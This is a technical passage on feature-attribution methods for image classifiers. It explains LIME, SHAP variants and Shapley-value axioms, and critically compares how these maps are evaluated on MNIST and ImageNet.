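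### What the slopes measure

The capped sum min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) with two white pixels is small enough to fit by hand. With each pixel as a superpixel and black as the fill, there are four possible copies. The output is 0 when both pixels are off and 1 for the other three. With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit has a slope of 0.5 for each pixel and an intercept of 0.25. It predicts 1.25 for the original image, but the true output is 1. No linear model can match all four outputs, and this one misses each by 0.25.

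With equal weights, a superpixel's slope is the average output over copies where it is on, minus the average over copies where it is off. Garreau and Mardaoui analyzed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape is spread over *p* superpixels, switching one of them on changes the output only when the other *p* − 1 are already on, which happens in 1 copy out of 2^(*p*−1). Each of these superpixels therefore scores about 1/2^(*p*−1), and LIME runs on an MNIST digit matched this formula. For a shape cut into five pieces, each piece gets 1/16 and the total is only 5/16, although hiding the shape changes the output by 1. The scores depend on how many superpixels the shape touches, including any that contain only a sliver of it.

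### Choices that change a LIME map

LIME's default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels by colour and position. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in the image, or an object partly covering another, can change the superpixels and therefore the regions LIME marks. *AttributionLab* tried three segmentation methods on a classifier whose relevant pixels were known. LIME passed the faithfulness test at both thresholds with segments from SAM, a neural network trained to outline objects. It failed at one threshold with quickshift or the Felzenszwalb algorithm.

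The default fill is the superpixel's own average colour. Quickshift picks patches of nearly uniform colour, so filling one with its average may hardly change it, and an important region can then score close to zero. A black fill can miss important black regions in the same way, as can integrated gradients with a black reference. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) instead uses a second network to fill in plausible content, because plain grey patches make the copies unrealistic.

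The weights depend on a kernel width ν, which is 0.25 by default. A copy with *s* of its *d* superpixels off gets the weight

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*))² / 2ν²)

For the capped sum, the original image has weight 1, the copies with one pixel off have weight 0.5 and the all-black copy has weight 0.0003. The all-black copy is the only one with a different output, but it now has almost no effect on the fit, so the slopes drop from 0.5 to 0.001. LIME with a narrow kernel therefore has the same problem with saturation as the plain gradient.

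With 100 superpixels, about 96% of the copies have between 40 and 60 superpixels off, and the default kernel gives these copies weights that range only from 0.34 to 0.67. Nearly all of LIME's evidence therefore comes from copies with about half the photo painted over, even though LIME is supposed to describe the classifier's behaviour on images close to the photo.

The copies are random, so a second run can give a different map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran LIME on 1,735 ImageNet photos in *SAM*, a study unrelated to the segmentation network of the same name. They found that maps changed with the random seed and with the number of copies. They also found that changing the number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. This is partly because random differences between seeds cancel out over many photos, so a stable average is weak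 evidence that one photo's map is stable.

Garreau and Mardaoui show that for smooth classifiers, LIME's scores resemble integrated gradients added up within each superpixel, with the painted-over image as the reference. They compared the top five superpixels from both methods on 1,000 ImageNet photos. The overlap, measured as the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.35 for Inception v3 and 0.43 for the smaller MobileNetV2, compared with 0.05 for random choice. For a network with one hidden layer, trained on small photos, the overlap was 0.99. The two methods therefore partly agree on large networks but often pick different regions.

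### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's earnings among its members. The members here are *d* features, either pixels or superpixels. Let *v*(*S*) be the classifier's output when only the features in the set *S* are present. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

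where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The formula is easier to understand as an average over orders. Start with every feature missing, add them one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output changes when feature *i* arrives. The average change over all orders is φᵢ.

In the capped sum, the first white pixel added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each pixel comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂), only the second pixel raises the output, so each pixel again gets half the change. For the shape detector, each of the *p* superpixels gets 1/*p* because it comes last in 1/*p* of the orders. With five superpixels, each gets 0.2, and the total is 1 instead of LIME's 5/16.

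Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT and several other methods all explain an output with a linear model of on/off features. They ask for three properties:

- local accuracy: the linear model's output for the full image equals the classifier's output, which is completeness when the intercept is the output with every feature missing;
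- missingness: a feature that is absent from the image being explained gets a score of 0;
- consistency: if the classifier changes so that adding a feature raises the output at least as much as before, whatever else is present, that feature's score doesn't fall.

Their uniqueness theorem states that Shapley values are the only scores with all three properties. The LIME fit for the capped sum lacks local accuracy because it predicts 1.25 instead of 1.

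The theorem as stated omits a necessary assumption, symmetry, which requires interchangeable features to get equal scores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample that always adds the features in the same order instead of averaging over all orders. For the function *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with three white pixels and a black reference, the last pixel added then gets 1 and the others get 0. These scores have all three properties, but the Shapley values are ⅓ each. Symmetry is easy to add, and few people would object to it.

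### Kernel SHAP

Calculating Shapley values exactly means running the classifier on all 2^*d* sets of features. Kernel SHAP avoids this by running a regression like LIME's on a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee prove that the slopes are Shapley values if the regression has no penalty, includes every set and gives a set with *k* features present the weight

π = (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

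where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of different sets of that size. The weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or *d*, so the linear model has to match the classifier exactly for the empty set and for the full image. In the capped sum, this forces the intercept to be 0 and the slopes to add up to 1. The two sets with one pixel have equal weights, which makes both slopes 0.5. The line now fits the original image and the all-black copy perfectly but predicts 0.5 for the other two copies, where the output is 1. Its total squared error is twice that of the equal-weight LIME fit, so Kernel SHAP gets local accuracy at the expense of accuracy elsewhere.

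Kernel SHAP gives nearly empty copies of the image the same high weights as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives high weights only to the nearly complete ones. With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a set with one or nine features present 70 times the weight of a set with five.

With a limited sample, the results are estimates. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) reports that Kernel SHAP's estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows, and that they do so faster when each sampled set of features is paired with the set of features it leaves out. The paper's comparisons used tabular datasets with at most 280 features, fewer than the pixels in an MNIST digit.

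More samples cannot correct a poor definition of *v*(*S*). Lundberg and Lee define it as the classifier's average output over all images that agree with this one on the visible pixels. Nobody knows the distribution of photos well enough to calculate that average, so they simplify it in two steps:

1. Assume that the missing pixels are independent of the visible ones. The program can then fill the gaps with pixels from any training images, without considering what is visible.
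2. Assume also that the classifier is linear. Averaging over many fills then gives the same result as a single run with the average image as the fill.

Neither assumption holds for images. Pixels depend strongly on their neighbours, so the first step can join the left half of a 3 to the right half of a 7. The network was never trained on such pictures, so its output for them may be a poor guide to how it handles real digits.

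### Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP

Deep SHAP speeds up the calculation by computing Shapley values for the inputs of each network component separately. It turns these values into multipliers and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. In practice it averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images, as Gevaert and colleagues describe.

Deep SHAP improves on DeepLIFT for max-pooling layers. In the earlier pooling example, DeepLIFT's software gave the first input twice the change in the output, but that input's Shapley value is 1, the correct total. A ReLU has only one input, so that input's Shapley value is the whole change in the output, and Deep SHAP gives the same result as the Rescale rule.

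But the Shapley values of the parts don't combine into the Shapley values of the whole. For the earlier network that computes min(*x*₁, *x*₂), Deep SHAP, like Rescale, gives 1 and 0 at (1, 3) with a black reference, although the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same point with *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. If the network multiplies the first two pixels and then the third, three white pixels get ¼, ¼ and ½, and a different order of multiplication moves the ½ to another pixel. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't apply to Deep SHAP's maps. Chen, Covert and colleagues classify the method as biased, which means its error doesn't disappear with more references.

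Gradient SHAP is the SHAP software's name for expected gradients, the variant of integrated gradients mentioned earlier. Over many random samples of a training image *r* and a number α between 0 and 1, it averages

(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) × ∂*F*(*r* + α(*x* − *r*))/∂*x*ᵢ

The result approximates the average of integrated gradients over the training images. This average equals the Shapley value for a linear classifier, but not in general. The method also gives 1 and 0 for the minimum with a single black reference. Like Kernel SHAP with random fills, it draws references without regard to the photo.

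### Why uniqueness does not settle which map is right

Lundberg and Lee state their theorem for a given way of converting on/off features into an image. Representing missing pixels differently changes the function *v* and can change the Shapley values for the same classifier and photo.

The earlier example of two pixels that are always equal, of which the classifier reads only the first, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose both are white in half of the images and the output is the first pixel's value. For an image with two white pixels, four ways of filling in a missing pixel give four sets of Shapley values:

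| Fill for a missing pixel | Pixel the classifier reads | Pixel it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 0 |
| Value from a random training image | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value that fits the visible pixel | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The values in each row satisfy all three properties under that row's definition of "missing". The first two rows contain baseline Shapley values, which use one fixed reference. The third contains marginal Shapley values, which assume that pixels are independent, and the last contains conditional Shapley values, which account for the correlation between pixels.

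Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version because it gives credit to features that the classifier doesn't use. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements, and the fitted model used only three of them. Conditional Shapley values gave the other seven non-zero scores, while baseline values gave them zero. Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If no training example shares any feature value with the input, a direct calculation gives every feature the same score, whatever the classifier does. Photos come close to this case, since two photos rarely match exactly on more than a few pixels.

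The argument for conditional values is that they test the classifier only on realistic inputs. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that fixed and random fills can create implausible examples and misleading scores. *InstaSHAP* (2025) repeats the criticism that such fills overemphasise the model's algebra and neglect the statistical structure of the data. Chen, Covert and colleagues recommend marginal values for finding out how a model computes its output, which is the purpose of an attribution map. But marginal scores depend on the classifier's outputs for unnatural pictures.

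Even with the reference image fixed, there is more than one way to score the pixels. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that baseline Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy one list of axioms about the classifier, and that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies another. The lists differ in one axiom. The list for baseline Shapley values includes demand monotonicity, which means that if brightening a pixel never lowers the output, it never lowers that pixel's score. The list for integrated gradients has proportionality instead, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs. For (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, and baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. The methods differ because integrated gradients uses dimmed copies of the whole image,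 while Shapley values use mixtures of original and blacked-out pixels.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the mathematical properties themselves may not match what people want from an explanation. We can still use the theorem to rule out scores that break its properties under an agreed definition of "missing", but it doesn't establish which definition to use or whether a map computed with several approximations is close to the exact values.

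### The cost for a digit and for a photo

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for both datasets. A digit has 784 pixels, which form about 10²³⁶ possible sets. Even a photo cut into 50 superpixels has about 10¹⁵ sets, far too many to evaluate.

To explain one MNIST digit, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples each for Kernel SHAP and for a version of LIME that scores single pixels. That is more than 60 runs of the network per pixel, which is feasible because the network is tiny. At the same ratio, a 224 by 224 photo, with 50,176 pixels, would take over three million runs of a much larger network. LIME's default of 1,000 runs is practical for photos only because it scores superpixels, which gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score.

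In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction. Hardware has improved a lot since then. At the speed Kim and colleagues measured for integrated gradients, 1,000 runs would take about five seconds, plus the time for segmentation and regression.

Deep SHAP needs roughly one forward and one backward pass per reference image, and Gradient SHAP needs one of each per sample. Both score all the pixels at once. Explaining a photo still takes longer than explaining a digit because each pass through the larger network is slower, and users may need more samples to get a stable map.

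## Erasing pixels to turn one MNIST digit into another

Erasing the left side of an 8 leaves something close to a 3. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues used this fact to test attribution methods. If an attribution map correctly shows which pixels make a network score "8" above "3", blacking out those pixels should move the network's output towards "3".

### How the test works

For an image of class *o* and a target class *t*, the test has four steps:

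1. Compute one map for class *o* and another for class *t*.
2. Subtract the second from the first, so that each pixel has a difference *D*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ(*o*) − *S*ᵢ(*t*).
3. Set the pixels with the largest positive differences to black, up to 157 of the 784 pixels (20%).
4. Measure how much the log-odds of *t* against *o* have risen.

The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of *t* divided by the probability of *o*. Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same sum, so the log-odds equals the logit of *t* minus the logit of *o*. If an 8 has a logit of 10 for "8" and 4 for "3", its log-odds is −6. If erasing pixels changes those logits to 5 and 7, the log-odds rises to 2, and the image's score is the increase of 8. The network might still not answer "3", since another digit could have a higher logit.

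The subtraction matters because an 8 and a 3 share their right-hand curves. These curves support both classes, so erasing them would be a poor way to turn an 8 into a 3.

Shrikumar and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, which labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly. It had no max-pooling layers, which DeepLIFT has difficulty with. They used an all-black image as the reference input for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. They ran each conversion, such as 8 to 3 or 8 to 6, on about 1,000 test images.

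DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule scored highest. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and using ten steps instead of five made little difference. Guided Backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it can miss evidence against a class. Switching various layers from RevealCancel to Rescale lowered DeepLIFT's score, so RevealCancel, rather than DeepLIFT in general, accounts for the top score.

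Guided Backpropagation's poor result may be specific to telling two classes apart. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient were always among the three best methods in the pixel-erasing experiments of *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022). The paper presents these experiments as an illustration of how erasing tests can mislead, not as evidence that the two methods produce better maps.

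### Is saturation rare on MNIST?

Gradient times input fails when a network saturates, but integrated gradients does not. Since the two methods performed about equally well, Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that neither saturation nor the sudden jumps in credit that a ReLU's bias can cause are common on MNIST.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients also performed similarly in other experiments. *DeepCSHAP* (2024) ran the erasing test on a network that computes with complex numbers, and gradient times input did about as well as one version of integrated gradients. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (2019) ranked pixels for a network that separates odd digits from even ones, and the two methods again performed very similarly.

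But a tie in this test is weak evidence that the two methods produce the same maps. The test uses only the order of the differences and which of them are positive. If saturation shrank every gradient in an image by the same factor, gradient times input would produce a much fainter map with the same ranking and get the same score. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods give identical maps under certain conditions, but equal benchmark scores don't show that those conditions hold.

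Gradients also depend on which output is explained. Shrikumar and colleagues explain the logit, which leaves out the saturation caused by softmax. With two classes, the gradient of the probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. At *p* = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001, so the probability's gradient nearly vanishes even if no hidden unit is saturated.

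This may explain an apparently contrary finding by Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*. They drew maps for ten images of a 0, the five that a small ResNet was most confident about and the five it was least confident about. For the digits the network classified correctly, saliency and gradient times input were both close to zero, while integrated gradients with ten steps still gave clear maps. They attribute the difference to saturation in the final layer. SHAP's maps were diffuse even with 7,300 sampled sets of pixels per explanation, though they thought more samples might help. They did not score any of the maps, and choosing the most confident images makes saturation more likely to appear.

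The original inference seems reasonable for the logits of one small network. It doesn't extend to the probabilities that many people explain.

### LIME and Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee extended the 8-to-3 conversion to LIME, Kernel SHAP and a revised DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values more closely. They used the same trained network and again erased 20% of the pixels, but tested only 20 random images. They ran Kernel SHAP and LIME with 50,000 samples per explanation and changed LIME to score single pixels. They reported that methods closer to Shapley values changed the log-odds more, which favours Kernel SHAP and the revised DeepLIFT over LIME and the original DeepLIFT.

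Scoring single pixels probably helped LIME, since a superpixel could cover a whole stroke, but it also makes the result weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained the logits, after a correction for the average over classes, while LIME and Kernel SHAP explained the network's final output. This may have put LIME and Kernel SHAP at a disadvantage, because the test measures a difference between logits.

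Twenty images are also very few for a test this noisy. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) reran the 8-to-3 conversion on a larger network and reported these changes in log-odds:

| Ranking | Average change | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 8.21 |
| Plain gradient | 11.92 | 17.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 20.11 |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 | 21.44 |
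| FullGrad, signed values | 12.93 | 18.20 |

The paper's own method, FullGrad, adds contributions from the network's biases to those from the pixels. If the spreads are standard deviations over images, an average over 20 images would have a standard error of about 4. Comparing methods on the same images removes some of that noise, but the gap between the plain gradient and integrated gradients is only 1.1. The spreads are also larger than the averages, so the erasures probably moved many of the 8s away from "3".

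*c-Eval* (2019) compared eight methods on 1,000 digits, using the networks from both 2017 papers. It holds each method's top 10% of pixels fixed and looks for the smallest change to the other pixels that changes the network's answer. If the fixed pixels matter, that change has to be large. Unlike the conversion test, it can brighten pixels as well as darken them.

The *c-Eval* rankings mostly matched those of Shrikumar and colleagues, but DeepLIFT's position differed for images that the network labelled 4 or 8. DeepLIFT was the winning method in the earlier test, and both papers used 8 as their main example. The difference isn't decisive, because *c-Eval* measures evidence for an 8 against every other digit, not just against a 3. The agreement on the other methods isn't independent confirmation either, because the *c-Eval* paper used the earlier rankings as the standard for judging its own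 score.

### What erasing to black can't test

Erasing pixels can turn an 8 into a 3, but not the reverse. Shrikumar and colleagues also tried converting 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, which likewise only remove ink. But a network may rely just as much on blank areas. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) found that the pixels most important to its MNIST network were those that could form a digit of the opposite class, including blank ones. Blank pixels are already black, so erasing them changes nothing, and a map that identifies them scores no better on the conversion test.

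The fill also matches the reference input. If the logits were linear in the pixels, no ranking could beat gradient times input. Methods with a black reference give black pixels no credit, so they never waste an erasure on one. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation can give black pixels credit, although the plain gradient still did well in the rerun.

A second experiment in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* shows how much this match can matter. It blacks out the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking should leave the output unchanged for as long as possible. With half the pixels gone, the output had changed by 0% for integrated gradients, 29% for the plain gradient and 82% for a random ranking. With 70% gone, the change for integrated gradients was still only 0.4%. The paper suggests that this is because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white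 and the removed ones become black. That seems right, since the bottom half of the integrated-gradients ranking can consist entirely of background, and blacking out the background changes nothing. The method therefore gets a perfect score there without ranking any of the digit's own pixels correctly.

Erased digits may also be unlike anything in the training set. The budget of 157 pixels is 39% of the 20 by 20 box that holds the digit, and the erased pixels don't have to follow a stroke. An 8 full of holes could change the network's output without looking like a 3. The random ranking in the table offers some reassurance, since its average change was only 1.41, but it is a weak control because many randomly chosen pixels are already black. Erasing random pixels from the digit itself would be a fairer comparison. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* uses a related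 method, selecting a group of pixels with a map and then erasing a random subset of that group.

The people running these tests usually had their own method to promote. RevealCancel won in the paper that introduced it, and so did the method introduced in *DeepCSHAP*. Lundberg and Lee's results favoured Shapley values. *CXPlain* (2019) compared its own method with LIME and SHAP on 100 images of 8s and 3s, but erased 10% of the pixels instead of 20%. This doesn't make the results wrong, but test designers have many choices to make. FullGrad normally takes absolute values, and that version lost to both gradient methods on the conversion test. A version that keeps the signs won, but did worse on the paper's main benchmarks.

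### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Hide&Seek* (2026) also uses 3s and 8s, and reports that LIME fails to find the important patches and that SHAP chooses similar patches from image to image. It supports this with pictures that mark the four top-ranked patches, but gives no score. It applied SHAP to a tree-based classifier and LIME to a separately trained neural network, so the pictures can't show which method is better.

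In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) measured how many pixels they had to change in a 1 to bring the probability of "7" to at least 50%, using a test that can add ink. They took a 1 and a 7 that differed noticeably in 109 pixels and copied those pixels from the 7 into the 1, one at a time. The ordering from ordinary Shapley values needed five pixels. Their own variant, which moves each pixel in ten small steps and comes closer to integrated gradients as the steps shrink, needed four. Ordering the pixels by how much they differed between the two images took 14.

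Shapley values therefore carried information about this network beyond the size of each change. But the experiment used a single pair of images, so a lead of one pixel over ordinary Shapley values means very little. Changing four or five pixels is also hardly enough to draw a 7, so the test may partly reward finding small changes that fool the network.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, ran deletion and insertion tests on 100 MNIST digits, with 100 random trials for each. They filled the missing pixels with random noise instead of black, so the fill no longer matched the background. Their comparison had no gradient methods and no ordinary LIME, but it included two relatives of LIME. DLIME fits its linear model to a cluster of real training images, and LINEX looks for explanations that stay stable when the altered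 copies change. These are some of the average probabilities over each test:

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX, their own method | 0.161 | 0.927 |
| DLIME | 0.459 | 0.713 |
| SHAP | 0.478 | 0.479 |
| LINEX | 0.585 | 0.629 |
| Random | 0.635 | 0.649 |

SHAP clearly beat random scores on deletion but clearly lost to them on insertion. Running only one of the two tests would have hidden this inconsistency.

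DFAX did much better than the other methods. It scores a pixel by how typical its value is of images the classifier gives the same label, compared with images given other labels. It doesn't examine how the classifier responds to changes in the image, so two networks that label the dataset identically would get identical maps, even if they used different pixels. Its results on this test suggest that it finds pixels that carry information about the digit.

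DLIME's second place is harder to trust. Li and Ting's pictures of the top 100 pixels show that DLIME's are mostly at the outer edge of the frame, where MNIST digits have no ink. Those pixels don't help identify a digit, but they are black in practically every training image, so the network never learned to cope with noise there. Adding noise at the edge could therefore lower the score quickly, and removing it first could restore the score quickly. If so, DLIME did well by finding the places where noise disrupts the network most, and its result is largely due to distribution shift.

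## Deleting and inserting pixels in ImageNet photos

Photos have no background colour that represents an empty pixel, so anyone who deletes pixels has to choose what to replace them with. They also have to choose how many pixels to delete at a time and when to stop. These choices affect which methods score well.

### From a curve to a score

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set the pattern for deletion tests on photos. They cut each photo into blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the blocks with an attribution map and replaced them with random colours, starting with the most relevant. After each block they ran the network again. They stopped after 100 blocks, which cover 15.7% of the photo, and repeated the process ten times because the colours were random. The score is the average fall in the output:

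(1 / (*L* + 1)) × Σₖ [*F*(*x*⁽⁰⁾) − *F*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the photo after *k* replacements and the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *L*. A higher score is better.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) delete pixels by setting them to a constant colour, a fixed number per step, until none are left. At 224 pixels per step, a photo of 224 by 224 pixels takes 224 steps. They plot the class probability against the share of pixels deleted and measure the area under the curve. A lower score is better because it means the probability fell faster.

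The following numbers are invented. Two maps rank the pixels of the same dog photo, and a tester deletes a quarter of the pixels at each step:

| Share deleted | Probability of "dog", map A | Probability of "dog", map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

We calculate the area by averaging the probabilities at the two ends of each step, adding the four averages and multiplying the sum by the step width of 0.25. The area is (0.55 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0) × 0.25 = 0.20 for map A and 0.40 for map B. The average fall is 0.56 for A and 0.40 for B, so A does better on both scores, though neither score shows why the probability fell faster for A.

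The insertion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside their deletion test, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photo and restores the most relevant pixels first. The probability should rise quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. If both tests used the same fill, inserting the most relevant pixels first would produce the same pictures as deleting the least relevant first, in reverse order. Insertion therefore checks whether the top-ranked pixels are enough for the classification, while deletion checks whether the network can do without them.

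### Testing the scores as well as their order

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Sensitivity-*n*, from Ancona and colleagues, also uses the size of the scores. The tester removes many random sets *S* of *n* pixels each and computes the correlation, over those sets, between

Σ *A*ᵢ (summed over the pixels in *S*) and *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* without *S*)

A perfect map would make the two equal for every set. When *n* is the total number of pixels, the only possible set is the whole image, and equality is the same as completeness.

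Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaces the correlation with a squared error and allows changes other than removal. For a random change *I* to the photo, it is the average of

(Σᵢ *I*ᵢΦᵢ − [*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* − *I*)])²

where Φᵢ is the score of pixel *i* per unit of change, as in a gradient. The first term is the fall that the map predicts and the second is the fall that occurs. For a map of contributions, such as integrated gradients, the predicted fall from removing pixels is the sum of their scores. Lower infidelity is better.

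A small invented example shows what these tests add. Suppose that removing each of three patches lowers a class's logit by 3, 2 and 1. A map with the scores 300, 2 and 1 has the right order, so it gets a perfect deletion curve. However, its Sensitivity-1 is 0.87 instead of 1, and its infidelity for single-patch removals is 29,403 instead of 0. A map with the scores 13, 12 and 11 still gets a Sensitivity-1 of 1, because correlation ignores a constant added to every score, but its infidelity is 100. Since methods use different scales, testers often multiply each map by the factor that minimises its error before computing infidelity. This lowers the first map's infidelity to 1.63.

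Both tests also cover the whole map, because the random sets include pixels of every rank, and they use the same altered photos for every method. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that infidelity uses the map only to calculate the predicted change. In a deletion test, the map also determines what the altered photos look like, so one method may score better than another because its photos look stranger.

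Infidelity scores depend heavily on how the tester changes the photo. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is optimal for tiny changes to single pixels, and that Shapley values are optimal if the tester removes sets of pixels with Kernel SHAP's weights. If the only change is from the photo to the reference input, every map that satisfies completeness gets a perfect score. A method can therefore score well because the test resembles the method's definition. For photos, Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove random squares, since removing scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain.

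Repeated runs of Sensitivity-*n* give noisy results on photos too, because a hundred random sets are a tiny fraction of the possible subsets of a photo's 50,176 pixels. Gevaert and colleagues removed random sets of superpixels instead and found a much higher signal-to-noise ratio on ImageNet.

### Results on ImageNet

Samek and colleagues tested the plain gradient on 5,040 ImageNet photos with an early convolutional network. The gradient did better than a random order but worse than layer-wise relevance propagation and deconvolution (which is related to Guided Backpropagation). They tested none of the other main methods.

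Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, a benchmark from 2023, used 5,000 validation photos, five per class. They report the average fall when the most relevant pixels go first, and the gap between that fall and the fall when the least relevant go first. Subtracting one from the other gives the middle column of this table for a ResNet-50:

| Ranking | Average fall, most relevant first (higher is better) | Average fall, least relevant first (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
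|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.591 | 3.015 |
| Random 16 by 16 patches | 0.596 | 0.589 | 3.039 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.204 | 2.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.332 | 2.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.332 | 2.323 |

All three methods beat both random controls in every column, although Grad-CAM's lead in the first column is only about 0.03. Their infidelity scores are 17% to 23% lower than those for random pixels, so most of the error remains. Li and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, DeepLIFT or SHAP. They excluded LIME from the photo tests because its superpixels would have made the comparison unfair.

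*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) includes LIME and DeepLIFT and uses black as the fill for deletion. These are its average ImageNet scores, with the spread over photos in brackets:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.014 (0.02) | 0.28 (0.19) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.029 (0.04) | 0.27 (0.23) |
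| SmoothGrad | 0.033 (0.05) | 0.34 (0.26) |
| RISE | 0.044 (0.05) | 0.50 (0.26) |
| LIME | 0.051 (0.05) | 0.34 (0.25) |
| XRAI | 0.086 (0.11) | 0.40 (0.26) |

RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed with their tests, applies thousands of soft-edged masks to a photo, one at a time, each hiding random parts of it. It then averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the classifier gives the masked photo. XRAI adds up integrated gradients within segments of the photo. The table ranks these methods, but without a random control it can't show that the lower ones are better than chance.

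Petsiuk and colleagues had no random control either. On a ResNet-50, they measured a deletion score of 0.122 and an insertion score of 0.694 for LIME, against 0.108 and 0.727 for RISE. Their insertion score for LIME is about twice the one in the survey, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. RISE also has an advantage in these tests because it builds its maps much as the tests score them, by hiding parts of the photo and recording the probability. Li and colleagues make a similar point about LIME's good deletion scores on text.

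Gevaert and colleagues compared LIME, DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and Kernel SHAP with random scores, using a ResNet-18 and 256 correctly classified photos. They filled deleted pixels with the dataset's average colour. In a worked example of their procedure, Deep SHAP and Grad-CAM did well against the random scores. Kernel SHAP and LIME were comparable but much slower. DeepLIFT's results looked very similar to Deep SHAP's, but Deep SHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the photos for most of the measures. This gain is fairly small, given that Deep SHAP has to compute a DeepLIFT map for every reference image.

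### Does the score fall because the photo looks strange?

Distribution shift may account for part of the fall in a class probability, and that part is not evidence about the map's quality. In the *M4* table, deleting random pixels produced 84% of the fall produced by deleting pixels chosen by integrated gradients. Random deletion eventually destroys the evidence for the class too, so this doesn't show how much of the fall is due to distribution shift, but the share could be large. Hooker and colleagues measured how much of the fall disappears when the network can train on the altered photos, as the next section explains.

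The altered pixels can also add false evidence. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network might classify an oval patch restored on a plain canvas as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred photo, which leaves no sharp edges around the restored patches. They keep a constant colour for deletion, where they say the aim is to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This seems to me a weakness in the test, since the pixels that fool a network fastest need not be the ones it relied on.

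Every method of filling in deleted pixels has a drawback. Blurring a small area barely affects the output, because a good network can infer the missing detail from what is left. Filling with the average colour hardly changes pixels that are already close to it. Random colours destroy more information but add sharp noise. A generative model can fill the gap with something plausible, but if it restores a dog's ear from the surrounding fur, deleting the ear will seem to have no effect.

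Gevaert and colleagues scored the same photos with average-colour, random and blurred fills. For deletion, the scores under any two fills had rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.87. For insertion, scores under the random fill correlated less with those under the other two, at 0.54 and 0.60. They computed these correlations across photos for each method and then averaged them, so the figures don't show whether changing the fill changes the ranking of the methods.

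Samek et al. and Gevaert et al. stop deleting after about 15% of the pixels, which keeps the pictures closer to real photos. Insertion can't benefit in the same way because it starts with all the detail removed. Deleting whole superpixels (about 100 per photo in Gevaert et al.) avoids scattering isolated specks over the picture but still leaves unnatural patches.

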